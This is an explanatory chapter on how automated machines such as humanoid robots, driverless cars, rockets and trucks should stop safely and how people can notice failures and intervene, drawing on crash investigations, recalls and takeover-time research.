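A category 1 stop suits the robot better. The motors stay on while it crouches or kneels, then lose power once it can no longer fall far. In 2025, Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. But someone may press the button because the balance controller or a leg motor has failed, and the robot needs both to kneel.

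The robot could also stand still with the power on. As with any category 2 stop, a single fault could then set it moving. A balancing robot may also have to step to stay upright when something pushes it, so a mechanic who leans on a "stopped" robot could make it move. The robot could instead cut power to its arms and keep its legs working, which would help a person caught in its grip. But dropping a heavy box would shift its weight, and the legs would have to compensate.

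An ISO working group has been drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots with *actively controlled stability*. These robots, whether on legs, wheels or anything else, must keep working to stay upright. Existing standards for robot arms and driverless industrial trucks mostly assume a machine that remains upright without power. In 2025, a study group on humanoid robots at the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, identified stability, classification and interaction with people as three areas that need new standards. A stability test would show designers how often a robot can be expected to fall while carrying out its own stop, a figure they now lack.

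Until that figure is low, the reliable protection is for people to stay at least the robot's height away, or for a fence to keep them there. A fall then damages only the robot, and cutting the power becomes acceptable again.

### How a designer chooses

European machinery law exempts a machine from having an emergency stop if the device would not reduce the risk, but an exemption does not tell the designer what the machine should do instead. The designer can work that out in four steps:

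1. List the states that the machine can still reach with the functions it has left.
2. Estimate the risk of getting to each one.
3. Estimate the risk of staying there until help comes.
4. Choose the state with the lowest total, and repeat the comparison when the place or the fault changes.

Let *R* be the risk of reaching a state, *h* the risk per minute of remaining in it, and *T* the number of minutes until someone recovers the machine. For small risks, the total is about

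*R* + *hT*.

A driverless car might be travelling in the right-hand lane of a motorway, next to the shoulder, with dirt degrading the sensor on its right side. It may miss a parked car or a person on the shoulder. It can stop in its lane or pull over, and a recovery crew needs 20 minutes to arrive.

All the figures here are invented. If the car stops in its lane on a motorway, the risk of a collision is 0.01% while it brakes and another 0.1% for every minute it stands there. On the shoulder, the risk while waiting is only 0.002% a minute. The risk in getting to the shoulder is 0.02% with a working sensor, 0.1% with the degraded one and 5% with no sensing on that side. On a quiet city street, the risk while waiting is 0.001% a minute in the lane and 0.0002% at the kerb. The risks of braking in the lane and of pulling over are the same as on the motorway.

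| Place and state of the sensor | Total risk, stopping in lane | Total risk, pulling over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, working | 2.01% | 0.06% | Pull over |
| Motorway, degraded | 2.01% | 0.14% | Pull over |
| Motorway, blind | 2.01% | 5.04% | Stop in lane |
| Quiet street, degraded | 0.03% | 0.10% | Stop in lane |

With the degraded sensor, the car should pull over on the motorway and stay in its lane on the quiet street. A rule such as "always pull over" or "always stop at once" would be wrong in one of the two places.

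In these totals, every collision counts equally. Hitting a person on the shoulder may do more harm than being hit from behind by another car, so a designer should multiply the probability of each collision by its expected harm. On the motorway with the degraded sensor, pulling over remains the better choice until a collision on the way to the shoulder is nearly twenty times as harmful as one in the lane.

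The result also depends on how soon someone can help. If a remote agent could get the car moving again almost immediately, it would not need to risk the shoulder. The two choices are equal when

0.01 + 0.1*T* = 0.1 + 0.002*T*,

which gives *T* ≈ 0.92 minutes, or 55 seconds. A company whose agents always answer within half a minute could reasonably let this car wait in its lane. The same policy would be dangerous on a night when the agents had a long queue. The car therefore needs to know how long the wait is likely to be, or assume the worst.

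The list may omit a better option. The car with no sensing on its right could keep to its lane at low speed for three minutes and leave by the next exit. If driving like this carries a risk of 0.2% a minute and stopping on the street beyond the exit adds 0.03%, the total risk is 0.63%, much lower than for either choice in the table. This works only if the fault is limited to the right side, so the car must also be able to diagnose its own faults.

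Continuing to drive can also be dangerous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, either because the software did not recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers an earlier recall, in which cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. If designers overestimate the danger of stopping, their cars will keep going when they should stop.

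### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved to get out of the traffic and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

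Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact and failed to register that a person was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and told NHTSA that its collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor scrape because the car moves for only a few seconds and then no longer blocks the lane. The software chose that response with a person under the car, when *R* was close to certain injury and no reduction in *hT* could justify moving.

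More accurate collision detection would help, but designers should also decide what the car does when it cannot tell what it has hit. A car that waits in the lane for a minute runs a small extra risk and can still pull over afterwards, but one that moves at once may cause an irreversible injury. So after any collision that might involve a person, the better default is to stay put until someone has checked, unless staying is plainly worse, as with a fire or an approaching train. This rule requires more human attention, since some cars will wait for a person after hitting a traffic cone. A remote agent may also be unable to see under the car and have to ask a bystander to look.

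California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because the regulator concluded that the company had not been open about the second movement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### People who need to stop or move someone else's car

Police officers and firefighters at an emergency often need to control a driverless car but have no transmitter for it. They use hand signals, flashing lights, flares and cones, which work only if the car can interpret them.

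On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that it had found a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders. The regulator had documented several cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or did not respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. He told the developers to prioritize the problem and expect meetings about their solutions before the end of the month.

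The letter does not name a company, but *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) identifies Waymo as the clear target. The letter also doesn't give the number of incidents or compare them with the record of human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances. It is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it doesn't show whether driverless cars are worse than other traffic. Morrison's point holds either way, because a car that cannot recognise a fire engine at work will make the same mistake at the next fire. NHTSA had no performance standard to apply, but according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, it has begun to develop one and is drafting its first major guidance for these developers since 2017.

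A stop button for the police would solve only half of this problem. An officer keeping traffic away from a crash wants the car to stop and stay stopped, but an ambulance driver behind it wants it to move. The car may be in a minimal risk condition for its passengers and still block the only way to a burning house. The risk *h* of remaining in a state therefore has to include harm to people far from the car.

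In November 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could stop for a police officer's hand signal but then enter the junction without permission. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面, 2026) reports that NHTSA's notice covers 4,488 cars running software older than an update of 17 September. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that these appear to be Waymo's whole fleet.

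The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

The emergency stop on a cart avoids this failure because its button latches. An officer's raised hand does not, so the software has to treat the order as still in force when a passing bus hides the officer. But it cannot hold the order forever, because officers sometimes leave without waving the last car through, so the designer has to decide what counts as a release. A wave from the same officer is clear enough. If the officer seems to have gone, the car could ask a remote agent to look, which would add a minute's delay and take a little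 of the agent's time.

A car also can't use a secret key to authenticate a hand signal. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what a car should do if the person who waves it through a red light is not a police officer. The car could stop for almost anybody who holds up a hand, but require much better evidence, such as a uniform and a clear junction, before it goes through a red light. But a stranger could then hold a car in place with a frightened passenger inside, so the passenger needs a quick way to reach an agent.

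Officials can also direct a car by speaking to a human operator. According to The Independent, a Californian law that took effect in July 2026 requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a device in each car through which police can talk to an operator. This works for an officer with one stalled car and a minute to spare, but much less well for a firefighter handling a hose. In a citywide emergency, the call could also end up in the same queue as hundreds of requests from cars.

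A driverless fleet needs less attention from its owner, but some of that work shifts to public services. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials said police are frequently called to help with stalled robotaxis. Austin city leaders said Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is a fair answer about the risk to passengers, but it doesn't address the harm a car can do by obstructing an emergency response.

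### The autonomy needed to stop

The harder a safe state is to reach, the more a machine must be able to do by itself to stop. A relay can stop a lathe. A car that stops in its lane has to follow the lane markings, and one that pulls over has to handle traffic and pedestrians. An aircraft has to find an airport and land. A remote operator could do some of this, but the designer cannot rely on one, since the machine may be stopping because it lost its connection to the operator.

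This undermines one of the main protections of an ordinary emergency stop, a circuit that does not depend on the task software. A car needs its driving software to pull over, and if that software has failed, it cannot be trusted to do so. Software updates also become a risk. In the school-bus recall of December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep Waymo cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and set off again while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its remedy gave staying stopped for the bus priority over moving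 out of its way.

A car maker therefore has to test the stopping behaviour again after almost any change to the driving software, including whether each stop lasts.

Designers can recover some independence by adding a second, simpler computer with its own power supply and a few separate sensors. If the main computer fails, the second only has to bring the car to the shoulder, and because it does less, engineers can check it more thoroughly. If it fails too, an even simpler layer can brake in a straight line. Each layer needs fewer working parts than the one above but leaves the car in a worse place. Designers also have to decide when control should pass down a layer, and a fault in the switching mechanism could stop a working car on a motorway.

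The other approach is to keep the machine away from places where a safe stop is hard to reach. In November 2026 a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic by weaving across the lanes, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Three other Waymos had entered an active construction zone the day before. California barred the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. Rivers reports that Waymo had counted 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes since the start of October, none of which led to a collision. The company had no software fix ready, so its cars are taking slower roads for now.

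## Whether a person can notice and act in time

The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes had no driver on board to correct them. A person in the driver's seat could brake without relying on a radio link, but people who supervise a machine that almost never requires intervention are often slow to notice when they need to step in.

### From a fault to a stop

Suppose a car drives itself along a motorway while its driver supervises. A lorry has broken down in the lane ahead, and the car's software has missed it. The driver has to do four things:

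1. Detect the lorry, which means looking at the road at the right moment.
2. Understand that the car is not going to brake for it.
3. Decide to take over.
4. Act, by braking hard enough.

Reliable automation makes it harder for a person to notice a problem, decide to intervene and act. After months without trouble, a driver looks at the road less. If the car has braked for every previous lorry, the driver has good reason to expect it to brake for the next one, and taking over may seem fussy. A driver whose foot is resting on the floor also has to move it further to brake than one whose foot is already on the pedal.

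Understanding the problem takes a supervisor longer than an ordinary driver, who can brake on seeing the lorry. The supervisor can tell that the car has missed it only when the car fails to brake at the usual point. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and normally slows by 3 metres per second every second, so that it starts to brake 150 metres before the lorry. Braking as hard as possible, at 8 metres per second every second, it needs 56 metres to stop. The supervisor therefore has to complete all four steps within the other 94 metres, which the car covers in about 3.1 seconds. A cautious supervisor could brake sooner, but would then keep overriding a car that was about to brake anyway.

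### Bainbridge's ironies and Endsley's conundrum

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

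Operators who only monitor a plant get worse at taking control of it. Their physical skills and knowledge fade without use. They also lack a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get this feel, but someone who has to take over suddenly starts without it. Something is probably wrong with the plant by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

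Monitoring an automated system is hard. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, for example, the controller may keep opening a valve to hold the pressure steady, so the reading looks normal until the valve can open no further. Requiring operators to write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions one by one if the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and better. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

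Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later called this problem the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The conundrum is that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less *situation awareness* (knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next) and are less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

It doesn't follow that better automation is always more dangerous. The result depends on whether failures become rarer faster than operators become worse at catching them. With invented numbers:

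| System | Failures a year | Share the operator catches | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Improved | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Much improved | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The improved system fails half as often as the original but has more accidents. The much improved system is the safest of the three, but a designer who assumed the operator would still catch 90% of failures would expect only 0.1 accidents a year, a fifth of the real number.

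### Keeping watch

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The evidence came from Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and a little over a quarter in each half hour after that.

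These results support a weaker claim than Bainbridge's. Attention declined early, but people still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals in the second hour. Real supervisors may do much worse, though, because Mackworth's pointer made about 24 double jumps an hour, while the supervisor of a good autonomous system may wait months for a single failure.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh came closer to their situation. People handled two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes failed to correct a fault. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People who only had to watch the engines did well in both conditions. This suggests that those with flight tasks had shifted their attention to the work that seemed to need it. Giving a bored supervisor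 other work can therefore make them more likely to miss a failure.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, and then an alert sounded or an obstacle appeared. Each study timed how long people took to brake, steer or press a button. The 520 average times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

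Comparisons within the studies show what changes that time:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| An alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| A sound, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |

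The rows for closed eyes and for sound are each based on five or fewer studies. A longer takeover time is not always worse, because people take longer when they have more time. Drivers who get a long warning check their mirrors and settle into the seat before they take over.

The mean of 2.72 seconds is just under the 3.1 seconds available to the supervisor on the motorway. But most people in the experiments reacted to an alert, while the supervisor has to notice unaided that the vehicle is not braking, and only five of the studies used real cars. The mean also does not show how long the slowest people took. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reported averages leave out drivers who never reacted, and that their analysis cannot show how much time would be safe.

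Starting to intervene is also different from regaining good control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use two end points for takeover time. Some measure until the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses the button for manual driving. This response is close to a reflex and varies little between situations. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

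*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner. But once the researchers accounted for drivers' spare mental capacity, situation awareness added little to predictions of when drivers deliberately took over.

After making a first deliberate input, the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre. In the studies that recommended a total warning time, Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further margin of 6 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 260 metres in those 8.65 seconds, so it would have to detect a situation it can't handle from that far away. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars already on sale warned their drivers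 only about half a second before the cars left the lane.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from ordinary driving to study 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that control their own speed and steering under supervision. It closely analyzes 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. The conflict typically took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, but in about a quarter of cases it lasted more than five seconds.

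That 78.5% sounds more alarming than it is, because time to collision can fall even while a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision rises only if the car decelerates, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*. Avoiding a collision takes half that deceleration, *c*²/(2*s*). With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, these thresholds are 3.3 and 1.7 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² will miss the vehicle ahead by 10 metres, but the time to collision will first fall from 3 seconds to about 2.8.

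Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 of the more worrying takeovers, those in which the gap was closing fast. In 40% of them, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's own data or appeared there late or inconsistently. These drivers had to detect the problem themselves, and they did. However, the collection contains only takeovers, so it cannot show how often drivers fail to step in.

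### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat with working brakes and steering. Uber's rules told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator:

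| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
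| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had tracked the woman for more than four seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If the software calculated after the pause that its permitted braking could not prevent a crash, it did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

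When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Based on the speeds and braking tests that the NTSB reports, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop with the hardest braking the road allowed. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have reached her, but at a much lower speed.

Streaming records show that the operator's phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Takeover experiments make this plausible for someone watching the road as a driver does, but they give less reason to think that a supervisor would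 watch like that for a whole shift.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that its driving system was disengaging, and the operator took manual control 3 seconds later, although the phone was streaming then too. The operator could respond to a clear alert at a fairly normal speed, but the car gave none when it first detected the woman. If it had, a 3-second response would have left 2.6 seconds before impact, and the car needed about 2.1 to stop. However, Uber could not have sounded an alert for every object beside the road. The software would first have had to recognise the danger, which it failed to do.

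The operator had completed this loop 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called the long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Uber had made this more likely by requiring a break only after four and a half hours of driving and by removing the second operator from each car about five months before the crash. Managers rarely looked at the camera recordings, yet they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

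### Responsibility without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that responsibility for an accident with an automated system can fall on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

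A company can unintentionally set up a human supervisor to take the blame for a flawed design. Suppose a firm knows that its software misses some pedestrians and hires a supervisor to catch those cases. If the supervisor fails, investigators find a person who was in the seat, had a brake pedal and had agreed in writing to pay attention. The designers who gave that person two seconds to intervene are harder to identify, and they may have made their decisions years earlier.

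Tempe fits this description only in part, because the operator had some control, broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Even so, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

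Defenders of human supervision can reply that supervisors should be given real control. Alerts help. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated*, which covers 51 studies, associates them with takeover times about 65% shorter. Practice and keeping phones out of people's hands also help. After the crash, Uber put two operators in each car again, gave them more training and installed a camera that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on.

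These measures would have made the Tempe crash much less likely, but each has a limit. An alert works only for dangers that the system recognises. The one-second gain came from repeating a takeover in the same experiment, so it may reflect expectation more than lasting skill. Training for rare faults is also difficult because, as Bainbridge notes, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Some differences between people may not respond much to training either. In *Highly automated driving*, an experiment on individual abilities, working memory was the main factor in whether drivers took over successfully.

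Extra operators are the most expensive remedy. Putting two people in a self-driving car may be reasonable during testing, but not in a commercial service that depends on having few operators per vehicle. The alternative is to change the job so that the operator no longer has to detect sudden failures. For example, a remote agent who guides a car after it has stopped can take ten seconds to think, because the job doesn't involve keeping watch.

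A company can test whether a supervisor has real control by measuring how many ordinary people in that job, several hours into a shift and with no warning, notice a staged hazard and respond in time. If most fail, the company cannot fairly blame the next person who does, or safely rely on a supervisor as a safeguard. The staged hazards should not be failures of the automation itself, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system when someone deliberately raises its failure rate.

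### Replacing the person with an automatic stop

Some failures develop too quickly for even an alert, well-trained person to respond. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

Rocket launches have moved in this direction. A rocket that veers off course can reach a populated area, so it carries a *flight termination system*, which shuts down the engines or blows the rocket apart. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched tracking data and sent the command by radio. An autonomous system does the same work on board:

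1. Before the launch, engineers set the limits of safe flight, based on where people are and where debris would fall.
2. During the flight, a dedicated unit uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to work out the rocket's position and speed.
3. It repeatedly calculates where the debris would land if the engines stopped at that moment.
4. If the rocket breaks one of the limits, the unit ends the flight without asking anyone.

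SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew in February 2017 with an onboard system in charge of destroying the rocket if it went dangerously off course. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers 6 kilometres in the three seconds a person takes to understand what is on a screen and press a button, and the place where its debris would land can move even further. The onboard system responds in a fraction of a second, needs no radio link and removes the risk that a bored operator will miss a problem.

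When a fixed rule triggers the stop, no one has the chance to see that the rule is wrong in that case. An officer might recognise that a strange reading comes from a broken tracking station and let a healthy rocket continue. A fixed rule can do this only if engineers foresaw the fault.

In practice, officers had little of this freedom. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron four minutes after launch because they had lost reliable tracking data, although the rocket was on course. Rocket Lab found that someone had left an error-correction setting switched off on a contractor's ground equipment. The officials had followed their rules, since they could not wait to find out whether a rocket they couldn't track was safe. Electron has used an autonomous system since December 2019, so corrupted data on the ground can no longer cause the same mistake. People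 still exercise judgement months before the flight, when they set the system's limits and have time to argue about them.

A system can be slow to stop even when the decision to stop it is fast. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the automatic system fired its explosive charges as designed, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 more seconds before it broke up.

Automatic termination suits rockets unusually well because engineers can define the danger as a line on a map and keep people out of the area below the planned route. If the system destroys a healthy rocket with no crew, the loss is only money. Cars are harder because braking violently for a plastic bag may cause a rear-end collision. Uber feared this kind of false alarm, so it relied on a person to act in the last second.

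The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working and no action from the driver. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These are a manufacturer's simulations, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. A simple braking system that needed no supervisor would probably have saved her life.

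Automatic stops work best where a wrong stop does little harm and the system can measure the danger directly, as with an object a few metres ahead. People are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to restart a stopped machine.

An automatic stop also has to keep working through long periods when it isn't needed, and an operator is no better at noticing that it has failed than at noticing any other rare fault. A launch crew can test a rocket's termination unit before every flight, but a car's emergency braking may go unused for years, so the car has to test it at every start and keep self-driving disabled if the test fails.

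## Temporary intervention without shutdown

*Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) proposes controls that temporarily change what a running system does, after which the automation carries on as before. It uses emergency braking in trucks to show why an on-off switch is not enough. Drivers can often switch the braking off. A driver who expects it to react wrongly near a motorway entrance might switch it off, then forget to switch it on again after passing the entrance.

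A simple example is the "party" button on some heating systems, which keeps the house warm for one late evening before the usual schedule resumes automatically.

Herrmann later developed the idea under the name *intervenability*. He observes that AI designers try to minimise what users have to do, in some phases to nothing. Users intervene only as an exception. Schmidt and Herrmann see no point in users staying involved while the system does what they want, and doubt that anyone could monitor it well for long. The interface should show users what they could change, let them change it quickly, and make it easy to end or undo the change. The automation stays active in the background during an intervention.

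*Autonomics* (2019) describes two situations in which someone needs to intervene while a delivery vehicle is working. In the first, a worker has dropped a contact lens in front of the vehicle, which cannot see it, and needs to stop the vehicle at once. In the second, emergency work blocks the vehicle's route, and someone has to tell it to use the ramp behind a certain building. A stop button would be enough to save the lens, but the blocked vehicle needs new directions to deliver its package.

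### Six levels of mental effort

Herrmann sorts temporary interventions into six levels:

| Level | Example | What the person has to plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause | A driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed | When to resume |
| 2. Take over | A driver steers through roadworks | The next few actions, mostly from habit |
| 3. Change a setting or rule | A passenger has the car go more slowly through beautiful scenery | What the new setting will do |
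| 4. Experiment | A householder raises an alarm threshold to see whether the heating really needs attention | What to watch for, and how to respond |
| 5. Change what happens later | A gardener reduces automatic watering for several days | Effects that will not show until later |
| 6. Change several processes | A household delays several power-hungry appliances until the sun is out | How each change affects the other processes |

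According to Herrmann, the mental effort of an intervention depends on how much planning it requires. Someone who pauses the system only has to decide when to resume. Steering takes many small actions, but a practised driver does most of them without thinking. From level 3 upwards, people have to predict the effects of a change, which is harder when the results are uncertain, delayed or spread over several processes.

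Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them in an experiment. Some boundaries between the levels are unclear. He puts a spoken command such as "slow down" at level 2 but driving more slowly through scenery at level 3, although a passenger might say "slow down" for both.

Planning is also only part of the effort an intervention requires. A driver who takes the wheel for ten minutes of roadworks has to pay attention the whole time, while a passenger who lowers the speed can go back to a book. In a system that should need little oversight, level 3 can therefore demand less of a person than level 2. Researchers could check this by giving people one task from each level and measuring how long each task occupies them and how many mistakes they make.

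### The truck brake

IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022) cites studies from six European countries which found that rear-end accidents involving heavy vehicles killed more than 1,000 people from 2016 to 2018. In over half of these accidents, the heavy vehicle hit one that was standing still or had just stopped, which is the situation emergency braking is meant for.

Drivers still need a way to override automatic emergency braking. Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, explains that the system cannot reliably tell what the driver intends, such as steering around an obstacle at the last moment, and that needless braking can endanger the traffic behind. In Herrmann's example, a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, and the truck brakes when its driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch the system off in such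 places and occasionally fail to switch it on again.

Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the system for a preset time and signals when it comes back. International rules for new trucks already contain something very like this. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 131 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish text of a United Nations vehicle regulation, gives drivers two ways to intervene:

- To cancel a single braking action, the driver can push the accelerator to the floor or steer sharply. The system stays on.
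- If the truck has an off switch, using it must take at least two deliberate actions. The system must come back within 15 minutes, and also whenever the driver restarts the engine. A warning light stays on in the meantime, and the driver can end the suspension early.

According to BMDV, the German transport ministry, the new rules apply at UN level to new vehicle types from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028.

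Suppose a driver switches off emergency braking at the start of a four-hour drive and forgets about it. With an ordinary switch, the truck has no emergency braking for all 240 minutes. With the timed switch, emergency braking comes back on automatically after at most 15 minutes. A driver who wants it off for the whole trip can still do that by switching it off 16 times.

Fifteen minutes is still long enough for the truck to travel 20 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour, while passing a 300-metre motorway entrance at that speed takes about 14 seconds. The rule sets only a maximum, so manufacturers may choose a shorter time.

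The countries and the industry had to negotiate over when a suspended brake should switch back on. An earlier proposal, which addressed a German concern, would have restored it as soon as the truck went faster than 30 kilometres an hour. That would reactivate the brake in the middle of most motorway roadworks, where a driver might have good reason to suspend it. OICA's *UN R131*, a counter-proposal from the vehicle manufacturers' international association, would have waited for 15 minutes of continuous driving above 70 kilometres an hour. Under that rule, the brake might never come back on in stop-and-go traffic, although it is most useful at the end of a traffic jam.

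It isn't clear how many accidents the timed return will prevent. Schmidt and Herrmann write that drivers who forget to switch the system back on "regularly cause accidents", but they give no figures. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that, of more than 500 truck drivers surveyed, 5% turn off emergency braking and 56% turn off lane keeping. It doesn't show how many of the 5% forget to turn emergency braking back on. Investigators could estimate the effect of the timed return by recording whether emergency braking was off at the time of each rear-end crash, and comparing trucks with and without the timed return.

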